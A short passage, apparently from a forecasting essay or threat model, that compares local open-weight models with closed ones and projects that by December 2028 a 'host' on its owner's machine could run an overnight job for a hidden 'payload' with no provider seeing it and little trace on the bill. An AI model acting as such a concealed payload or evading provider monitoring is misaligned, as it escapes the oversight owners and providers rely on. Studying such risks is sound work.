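Models that fit on ordinary equipment are further behind. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model for a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best for a single processor scored 23 points below. If such models trail closed ones by a year, in December 2028 they will match the best closed models of December 2027, with horizons of 140 to 400 hours, or about 4 to 12 hours after the same division. A host running on its owner's machine could then finish an overnight job for a payload without any provider seeing the text.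 The owner could still switch the host off, but would have to find the payload without a provider's help, and the bill would show almost no sign of it.
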